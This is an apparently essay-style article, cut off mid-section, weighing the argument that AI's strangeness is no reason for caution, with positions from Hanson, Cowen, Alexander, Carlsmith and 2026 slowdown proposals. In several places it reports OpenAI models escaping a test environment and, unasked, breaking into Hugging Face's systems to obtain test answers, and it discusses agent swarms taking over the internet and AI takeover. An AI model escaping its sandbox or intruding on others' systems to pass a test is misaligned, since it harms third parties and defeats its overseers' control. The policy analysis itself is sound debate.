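# Is the strangeness of a future with transformative AI a reason for caution? The "nature of revolution" objection

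## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the term roughly this meaning in 2016. A system qualifies because of how its use affects work, wealth and power, whatever its design. Some people who expect such systems want caution, which here means any measure that delays, limits or sets conditions on AI development, from required testing to a ban.

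The "nature of revolution" objection is a reply to these people (the cautious, for short). Its supporters, the objectors, observe that every technological revolution looked strange beforehand and brought harm along with benefit, and conclude that the strangeness and mixed effects of transformative AI are no reason to hold it back. The label describes only the form of the argument, which has three main versions. The economist Robin Hanson argues from the record of technologies that societies have blocked. Tyler Cowen, also an economist, argues that nobody can foresee the course of a revolution. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that technology has always ended some people's way of life.

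### The argument in premises

1. Past technological revolutions seemed strange to the people who lived before them.
2. Those revolutions had mixed effects: large benefits and large harms from the same technology, often falling on different people.
3. Going ahead with them was nevertheless right on balance.
4. Transformative AI is a case of the same kind.
5. Therefore the strangeness and mixed effects of transformative AI do not justify caution.

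Both sides largely accept the historical claims in premises 1 and 2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, places AI in "a long line of technological miracles" and says it brings risks "like many technologies before it". He accepts much of the resemblance to earlier technologies but draws the opposite conclusion from the objection and calls for a slowdown.

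Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "right on balance" is compared with. Most people will accept the premise if the alternative is never having industrialised. But a person can be glad that steam engines spread and still think that boiler inspections should have come sooner. To rule out the milder kinds of caution, objectors need the stronger historical claim that going ahead freely turned out better than going ahead under conditions would have.

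Premise 4 places AI in a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. Michael Dickens (2026) rejects that placement in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, complaining that many animal advocates expect AI to matter about as much as steam power or the internet did, and in much the same way. He finds only two futures plausible, one in which progress slows and one in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) makes the world radically weird. If he is right, the fate of earlier revolutions is a poor guide to this one.

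The conclusion can be read as the weak claim that strangeness and mixed effects do not justify caution by themselves, or as the strong claim that people should resist caution. The five lines above support only the weak claim, though they can seem to support both.

The weak reading does apply to some of the personal comments that signatories added to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies. Will Yager of Anthropic compares AI with splitting the atom, which held immense benefit and immense risk, and infers that the world should take its time. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, argues that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it. An objector can fairly answer that electricity was transformational and had mixed effects, yet few people now wish it had come later.

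Other advocates of caution do not base their case on strangeness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they grant that the consequences of AI will be weird, sympathise with readers who find this hard to accept, and ask them to weigh the arguments and evidence anyway. The weak reading of the objection therefore does not count against their position.

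The strong reading needs further premises about the size of the danger and the cost of delay. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if developers go ahead at full speed, *q* the probability if they delay, *L* the loss that a catastrophe would bring, and *D* the cost of the delay itself in cures, income and security forgone. Delay is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*.

An objector who holds the strong reading must say that this inequality fails for every proposed measure. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year delay lowered that chance to 1 in 5. The delay would then be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than twenty times as bad as going two years without the benefits. Premises 1 to 3 have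 no bearing on such numbers. Premise 4 bears on *p*, but only if AI resembles earlier technologies in the size of its worst outcome as well as in its strangeness.

The gap between *p* and *q* matters as much as *p* itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If it were fixed, delay would not reduce it, however great the danger. In his September essay he also argued that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this account, an objector could have been right in 2023 and wrong in 2026 even if the historical premises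 had not changed.

One could also dispute *D*, and the usual worry in the United States is China. If a delay let a less careful developer take the lead, *q* could even exceed *p*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would take away a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. These are one analyst's estimates about policies that no government has tried.

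### Three senses of strangeness

People call a future strange because it is unfamiliar, because it repels them, or because they cannot predict it.

An unfamiliar future differs greatly from the present, though a patient writer could describe it. Dickens quotes an analogy from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo imagines a typical person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years. Henry VIII's quarrel with Rome comes in February of the first year, and everything since 1920 happens in the last year. The analogy is meant to convey what life might be like beside AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people. Premise 1 is most plainly true of this kind of strangeness, since the fact that a visitor from 1520 would find 2020 bewildering is not a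 reason to object to 2020.

A repellent future is one that a person can picture well enough and does not want. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) opposes what he calls "handoverism", the willingness to give the future over to AI. His opposition extends to aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that acts as people intend, so malfunction is not his only concern. History gives the objection less support here. Many people have recoiled from changes that their descendants came to value, but dislike of an outcome can also be a considered judgement about its worth, and other people's past mistakes do not refute that judgement.

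Nobody can say what an unpredictable future contains. Dickens's list of possibilities runs from Dyson spheres (structures that would capture a star's energy) and digital minds to "still-weirder things that nobody's conceived of", and only the last item is strictly unpredictable. A small example of unpredictability came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. The models got out of their test environment and, without being asked to, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the models had concluded Hugging Face might hold the solutions. This kind of unpredictability limits objectors' forecasts as much as those of people who urge caution.

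### The precautionary principle

One natural defence of caution is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify which measures to take, and their costs must still be weighed. Someone can accept it together with the weak reading of the objection, which is that a technology's strangeness does not show that we should hold it back.

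Under the strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity until its proponents have shown it to be safe. For AI, this would mean that no company could train a more capable model until it had shown that doing so was safe.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. If a government refuses nuclear power for fear of accidents, utilities may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. If a drug regulator demands longer trials, it protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die waiting for useful ones. Nobody has shown either the activity or its prohibition to be safe, so a consistent follower of the strong form must reject both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the risks that come readily to mind and neglect the others. He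 does not object to the weak form in the same way.

Sunstein's charge applies to AI with little change. Amodei says he feels the urgency of AI's medical benefits because his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Slow development has victims like him, so the cautious cannot settle the matter by invoking the strong form. Nor does Sunstein's argument create a presumption in favour of going ahead, since the strong form rules that out too.

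### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The dispute became practical in 2026. In July 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for American support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Amodei's essay followed in September and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed publicly, and so did Elon Musk, according to Financial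 Express in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay. Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The US government has not yet decided anything binding. The accord that company heads signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and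 WPXI describes him as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. However, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

There is less agreement than the list of famous signatures suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July letter because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the companies are holding back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of its training run and the postponement. It also notes that Anthropic had already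 disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay probably happened, but we have only the company's word for its length and purpose.

### What counts as caution

Current proposals would have developers do very different things. Amodei's outline for a law begins with risk assessments, independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. A company might also wait longer before releasing a finished model to the public. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because the company keeps building in the meantime and capabilities grow as fast as before.

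Waiting periods act directly on development. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reports that Amodei wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI would instead set successive capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's proposal applies the strong precautionary principle only at those thresholds.

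Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to go further. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year, which they think is probably too little. Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The most restrictive of these proposals is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, which Common Dreams (2026) describes in *As Anthropic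 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He agrees with the objectors about a permanent ban but disagrees with them about a two-week wait. These positions are consistent because *D* differs enormously between the two cases. An objector who holds the strong reading has to show that even a two-week wait does more harm than good.

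## The argument from the record of blocked change

An objector who claims that even a short wait does more harm than good needs evidence of what happens when people hold a technology back. Robin Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, thinks there is such evidence in history. He argues that societies have often blocked big changes and that this has, on average, left them worse off. He made this argument after an earlier one about why people fear AI.

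### Why a vivid future frightens people

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT introduced the public to language models, Hanson proposed an explanation for the alarm that followed. In four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had found that most people feel vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. His book *The Age of Em*, about a society of human minds copied into computers, had this effect on readers. People usually calm themselves by dismissing such futures as science fiction, but that is harder to do when a chatbot talks like a person.

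Hanson went on to argue that a future without AI ought to disturb the same people. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technological and economic change. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If so, people's descendants will soon have values very unlike their own, perhaps while the older generation is still alive and has less power than they do. Those descendants would be as "unaligned" as any machine. In the most feared AI scenario, a single system rapidly improves itself and takes over. Hanson saw this as close to the default future without AI, except that the descendants are machines, the change comes faster, and one all-powerful AI is less likely than a world of competitors to respect the property of obsolete humans.

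He concluded from this that earlier generations would probably have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had foreseen them. If long-run change has been good, that is partly because people did not see it coming. So he thought it dangerous for the public to foresee change clearly, since people might stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ended.

This account explains why people might fear AI whether or not it is dangerous. But it is hard to test, because Hanson also gave nearly the opposite explanation that spring. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for Quillette, he wrote that fears "expand to fill the vacuum left by our lack of knowledge". If people become afraid both when they see the future clearly and when they cannot see it, the theory fits any fear. It also fits ordinary voters better than those leading the calls for caution. Hanson has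 since granted that most of those who warn of AI doom welcomed some earlier big changes, and a general dread of the future cannot explain why someone happy with vaccines and the internet fears superintelligence.

The differences Hanson lists may also matter more than he allows. For most people, the main question is whether obsolete humans keep their property and their lives. Hanson asks his readers how sure they are that fast-changing human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill their elders. A reader who is fairly sure has a reason to fear a future run by AIs more than one run by those descendants.

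### The burden of proof

In 2026 Hanson turned from people's motives to the historical record. Big changes have come much faster over the last few centuries, and almost every one was unprecedented by some measure. Opponents could always say that this time was different and describe a way for it to end in huge losses. Sometimes they blocked the change, at least in one region and for a time, and on average those regions did badly. Hanson accepts that each change probably did carry a risk of huge losses, but before he resists a particular change he wants concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad compared with past changes.

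He then considers the reasons people give for treating AI as an exception. He denies that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent, and that their effects are impossible to forecast. He accepts that AIs may be more capable than people, may lie, and may change more of society more quickly. But he does not think these differences put AI in a different class from earlier big changes, most of which also had some unprecedented feature.

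By asking for concrete reasons for caution, Hanson accepts that such reasons could be enough. His demand therefore combines the weak reading of the objection with a presumption in favour of going ahead. Advocates of caution can accept the weak reading and try to overcome the presumption. Amodei's two reasons for a slowdown, self-improvement and swarms of agents, are at least the kind Hanson asks for. They may be mistaken, but the history of other technologies cannot show that they are.

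The record supports a presumption against a high risk of extinction, but not against a low one. Suppose that history offers 100 comparable big changes and that none ended in human extinction. If each had the same chance *r* of doing so, the probability of 100 escapes in a row was (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3%. So anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25% needs to point to something specific about AI, and Hanson's demand is reasonable here. But we cannot use the same record to distinguish a risk of 2% from no risk. By the inequality given earlier, a delay that lowered the risk from 3% to 2% would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than a hundred times as bad as the delay, and most people would say that extinction is far worse than that. The calculation is also too favorable to the objectors, because if an earlier change had caused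 extinction, nobody would be here to count it.

Hanson's wording is consistent with a risk of this size. He grants that AIs might kill the people who made them but says this is hardly something to expect. When a reader challenged him, he explained that expecting an event means giving it a probability above one half. A person can agree that the disaster is unlikely and still want to give up a good deal to avoid it.

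Hanson also accepts some caution. In the Quillette essay he favours extending liability law to AI failures that could hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, and perhaps requiring those organisations to carry insurance. (For sudden mass unemployment he proposes a separate private policy, which would pay out of a worldwide portfolio of assets such as AI hardware, energy and land if AI took most jobs.) Mandatory liability insurance would restrict development, because a company could not run a dangerous system that insurers refused to cover. Hanson's objection is therefore to pauses and bans. However, the threat of damages deters a company only up to what it and its insurer can pay, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

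### Would the same reason have stopped the printing press?

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson responded to an open letter, signed by more than a thousand people, that asked for a six-month halt to the training of larger AI models. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and in 2023 he was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. He first asked the signatories whether their rationale would have applied to "basically any nascent technology", such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet. It would have, if the only reason for a pause is that nobody knows the implications and that bad people will misuse the invention. He wanted the signatories either to say openly that Europe should have paused the printing press to avert its religious wars, or to give a better reason.

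He also asked why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when to resume, and how people who had been mocking language models as unimpressive could now call them a danger to humanity.

Aaronson did not defend the strong reading. He thought extreme caution about AI "far from absurd", did not rule out that advanced AI might one day need the safeguards used for nuclear weapons, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough for him to back a pause. He also judged that Yudkowsky's position passes the test. On that view, AI differs from every earlier technology because it could one day be to humans what humans are to orangutans. Aaronson did not share the position because he found too many gaps in the causal story from the next training run to the death of everyone. He could as easily imagine a story in which AI saved the world, and he saw no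 reason to think the first a thousand times likelier than the second. A commenter on his post replied that a shutdown could make sense even at 50/50 odds.

The test sorts the arguments of 2026 quite well. The comments on the July open letter that compare AI with atom-splitting or electricity fail it or nearly fail it. Amodei's September argument passes because it relies on things that printing presses and radios never did, such as designing better versions of themselves and breaking into another company's systems to get test answers.

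One can also answer yes to Aaronson's question without embarrassment. Alexis Hunt, another commenter on Aaronson's post, said that her reasoning does apply to any technology. She said that governments should have time to prepare when people already know roughly which harms to look for, and suggested 18 months. She called it incoherent to wait until every unknown danger is known. Few people would be ashamed to have wanted such preparation time for early aviation. The question is embarrassing only for people who want to stop one technology for a reason they would reject for all the others.

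Passing this test would not satisfy Hanson. In his view, almost every big change has had some feature that no earlier one had, so a critic can always find a reason that applies only to the newest technology. The critic must also show that the new feature makes a bad outcome more likely. Self-improvement meets this requirement if it leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes, which is why Amodei gives it so much weight.

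### The popular version

Many writers make the historical argument without comparing places that blocked a change with places that allowed it, as Hanson does. The best known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, in a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He says that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. He concedes that many of them also led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. The history therefore cannot show whether AI is dangerous. To argue that it is not, he relies on a separate claim, that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a "category error" because a machine is not alive and has no goals. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were not alive either, and they did harm whether or not they had goals in Andreessen's sense.

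More recent versions are simpler. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that technology makes lives better. John Stossel's Townhall column *Free AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", who calls technology "a friend of humanity" because of its history. Stossel adds that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted mass unemployment from automation. These arguments show at most that having modern technology is better than never having had it, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies.

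### From regional blocks to a global pause

Hanson does make a comparison, so the quality of his evidence matters more. He gives no list of cases and no figures. When a reader asked what had ever been blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear power, which several large countries still use. Averages of this kind also have two general problems. First, a government that forbids a useful invention may govern badly in other ways, and people may then blame the ban for harm those other failings caused. Second, if the opponents of some change were right, the change may have died out everywhere, leaving no thriving adopter to compare the blockers with, and a count can easily miss such cases of successful resistance.

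Even a reliable average would not apply directly to a global pause. A kingdom that forbids railways while its neighbours build them loses trade to them and perhaps a war. If every kingdom forbade railways, none would fall behind, though everyone would still travel slowly. Part of the harm that Hanson observes thus comes from being overtaken, and a pause that everyone kept would avoid that part. But a lone kingdom that later changes its mind can copy its neighbours' best engines and learn from their accident reports, which would be impossible if every kingdom had paused.

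Comparing regions also misses harm that crosses borders. A country that refused coal throughout the nineteenth century would have stayed poorer than Britain, and its climate would have warmed anyway. Comparing the two countries would reveal the wealth that coal brought but not the warming, because both would have warmed. The catastrophes that the cautious fear from AI would also reach countries that had refused to build it. We can therefore learn little about dangers of this kind from a record of regional blocks, however many cases it contains.

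The record is better evidence about a slowdown by one country alone. Thierer has this case in mind when he warns in Townhall that China is waiting to take the lead. The United States would be in much the same position as the kingdom without railways if it held back and China did not, although it starts some months ahead.

Hanson also objects that a global pause might never end. He says that in the past, blocked changes usually came back because of pressure from outside, and nobody would be outside a worldwide pause to apply it. He also knows of no case in which a committee had the power to hold a change back until it seemed good and then let it through. *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), by Katja Grace, a researcher who wants AI development stopped soon, calls this fear bizarre. Grace compares it to that of a burning man who will not let anyone put out the flames in case he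 can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), gives a more mechanical reason to worry about a pause. It argues that rapid progress in AI depends on a surge of investment, and that investors are easily scared off. A pause would probably break the momentum and bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. Progress would then depend only on steady improvements in computer chips. This is a plausible account of how a two-year pause might become a twenty-year one, but it is less convincing as an account of a permanent halt, because cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of starting again.

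Hanson also argues that a pause would teach us little, because most of what people learn about AI comes from using it. But companies would go on learning if they stopped only the training of larger models and kept using and studying the ones they had. Aaronson reports that a friend in academic AI signed the 2023 letter for this reason. Researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT that became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later. Aaronson tells the story as a joke about conference deadlines, but it suggests that companies release new models faster than researchers can study them. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, Hanson's point was strong then but has since weakened.

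Hanson's remaining worry is about the power needed to enforce a pause everywhere. Some authority would have to watch, and if necessary coerce, every government and company with enough computers, and he finds that frightening. The fear has some basis, since Yudkowsky has said that governments should be ready to enforce a shutdown with military strikes on data centres. A smaller case came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to halt Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the halt as proof that governments can pause AI, although he thought the stated grounds foolish and the motives bad. Prakash Narayanan, who was interviewing him, called it "a little bit of a small tyranny". If even a supporter of pausing thinks the government acted for bad motives, Hanson has some reason to distrust a much larger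 power. But the worry is stronger for larger measures, so it counts heavily against a worldwide ban and hardly at all against Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### The charge of "othering"

A moral objection underlies these. In the Quillette essay, Hanson says that people who fear AI are "othering" it, by which he means singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it is different. He repeated the charge in a September 2026 post, *Don't Other AIs*.

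The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this charge in a series of essays on otherness and control. In his reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder or seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false. If they are, the only remaining explanation for the extra fear is partiality towards one's own group.

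Carlsmith first points out that Yudkowsky and those who think like him generally care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and have no prejudice against silicon. He also argues that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes to murder people and is about to become powerful, his neighbours are right to try to restrain him, and liberal tolerance doesn't require otherwise. The question is whether AIs would differ from us in that way.

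Hanson has two reasons to think not. First, companies will design AIs to fill jobs shaped for humans, so AIs will think and act roughly as humans do. Second, humans mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, which can restrain AIs as well. Working adults could band together to rob and kill the retired, he notes, but they hold back partly because the next such coalition might turn on them. Carlsmith considers this part of the case under-argued. A system can learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, and the threat of punishment works only while the people making it are strong enough to carry it out. They may not be if AIs come to hold most of the military and economic power. Retired people don't run the police and courts that protect them, but those who run them expect to retire one day.

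Carlsmith finds the other half of Hanson's case more interesting, the claim that future humans will also have alien values. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates. But suppose Hanson is right, and human values will drift until the future contains nothing that people today would care about, even after full reflection. Someone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to steer human culture more, not to worry less about AI.

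Hanson's natural reply is that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later ages. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad of the process that produced its own values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. It makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would approve of how things turned out. If good arguments could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values over the centuries. On his account, the Greeks might have remained horrified however long they reflected, in which case their example gives no reason to let values drift. His claim that progress depended on ignorance faces the same difficulty, because the people who now call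 the result progress got their values from the process they are judging.

Carlsmith does not dismiss the charge altogether. He shares Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations will value, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel it too. A commenter on his essay says he overlooks Hanson's point that AIs need not unite against people. Clever humans could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they do not think of themselves as a group and have conflicting interests. Another commenter replied that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs reliably side with humans. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against Hanson here, since many agents took part in it together, although they came from one company and were working on the same test.

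## The argument that nobody can foresee a revolution

Hanson uses the history of technology to estimate how big changes usually turn out, but Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason, argues from the same history that nobody can foresee how any particular one will. On this view, people who expect disaster from AI claim to know something that nobody can know. Cowen set out the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 essay on his blog Marginal Revolution.

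### Cowen's argument

Cowen says most living Americans have spent their lives in unusual calm, in a bubble outside history. Their country's dominance of much of the world kept them physically safe, and they saw no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI will end the technological calm, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the political calm. In his view hardly anyone is ready for this, and he expects panic, disorientation and great upheavals in people's fortunes. He thinks the good should considerably outweigh the bad, but accepts that there will be a lot of bad.

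Cowen argues that when people began using printing, fossil fuels and fire, nobody had any real idea of what each would change. He thinks they were still right to go ahead. He accepts that we can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but thinks nobody is good at forecasting the medium or long term.

Cowen thinks so many thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting doom because it is easier to destroy than to create. A story in which everything ends is easy to tell, but a story in which society adapts has too many parts for anyone to work out in advance. So people who reason about the future from a blank slate become gloomier the longer they go on. At some point, he says, their "inner Hayekian" should pull them back. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among so many people that no single planner can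 gather it. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. On this view, extinction caused by AI is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

Cowen expects readers to object that they would not board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He replies that they cannot stay on the ground. He argues that the calm is ending anyway, so what matters is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. In his view, AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks (threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects), and a longer period of American leadership. If Americans wait, China may build it first, and he sees no chance of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

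This argument is compatible with safety research, which Cowen supports. He sees work on alignment as a way of improving AI, much as people improve other technologies, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

### What probability agnosticism gives to extinction

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it was plainly a mistake to infer from agnosticism about AI's effects that we should go ahead with it. His post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In his example, astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and few people would find that reassuring.

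Alexander looked for a better argument behind Cowen's words. Perhaps Cowen has a base rate in mind: there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity. Alexander answers with a rival base rate. About a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one, and each time the older one disappeared. The first list suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so somebody has to argue for using one of them, and Cowen had not. (The second list is weaker than Alexander makes it sound, because some of those species may simply have evolved into their successors.)

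Alexander suggests that Cowen may instead be counting scenarios. If extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance might seem to be 1%. By that method, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking up more reasons for its visit, such as a religious duty to hand out gingerbread cookies. Alexander also considers the rule that a danger has zero probability until somebody proves it. He blames this rule for early advice that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people.

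The mistake about counting is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 detailed futures, no two of which can both happen, and gives each a probability of 0.1%. Cowen is right that each one is unlikely. But the chance of extinction is a sum,

P(extinction) = P(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + P(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + P(*s*<sub>k</sub>),

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>k</sub> are all the futures in which humanity dies out. If there are 200 of these, the chance is 20%. Human survival is also a sum of unlikely futures. So the claim that all specific scenarios are unlikely, which is true, leaves the chance of extinction completely open.

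Alexander's rule for complete ignorance has a similar weakness. He says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to the statement that AI will kill everyone, the rule gives 50%. But if we list three outcomes (AI never becomes very powerful, it does and people survive, it does and they die) and treat them equally, the probability that AI kills everyone is a third. Someone who is completely ignorant has no basis for choosing between these two ways of dividing the possibilities. Alexander does not base his own estimate of 33% on this rule, and says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time. He objects that Cowen gives no estimate at all. "Distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%.

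Cowen answered the same month in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's post a gross misrepresentation. Among other things, he said Alexander had ignored China, historical reasoning, and "Knightian uncertainty". The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A person facing Knightian uncertainty can reasonably refuse to name a probability, or give a range as wide as 0.1% to 50%.

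This position is respectable, but it is not the one in Cowen's essay. Someone who cannot put odds on extinction cannot call it a distant possibility either, because "distant" is a statement about the odds. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher asks whether colleagues who dismiss AI risk are confident that the risk is negligible, or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. An agnostic cannot be confident that the risk is negligible, so Cowen needs some other reason to set it aside.

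People who refuse to put odds on a danger do not generally take that as a reason to go ahead. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* describes how insurers struggle to price AI's dangers because the threats are new and the evidence is thin. This is an example of Knight's uncertainty. Insurance Services Office, which provides standards for the industry, has released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and several big firms have asked regulators to let them exclude such threats. But a society that turns down a technology may give up cures, which is a greater loss than the premium an insurer gives up by turning down a risk.

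Others share Cowen's doubts about numbers but still take the danger seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* harshly criticizes AI researchers for trading personal estimates of the chance of extinction when, it argues, nobody has a framework for producing them. But it also warns against dismissing the researchers' fears as company propaganda. In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), a columnist argues that because the risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain", slowing down is rational.

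Cowen probably means that if long-range predictions about technology are worthless, people should ignore them and let technologies develop, since that policy has usually worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a long reply to the essay, reads it this way, as an application of the faith in economic growth that Cowen sets out in *Stubborn Attachments*. This argument, unlike the one Alexander attacks, is not a fallacy. But like Hanson's, it depends on the good record of earlier technologies, and we have seen that such a record cannot rule out a risk of 2% or 3%.

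### What people can foresee

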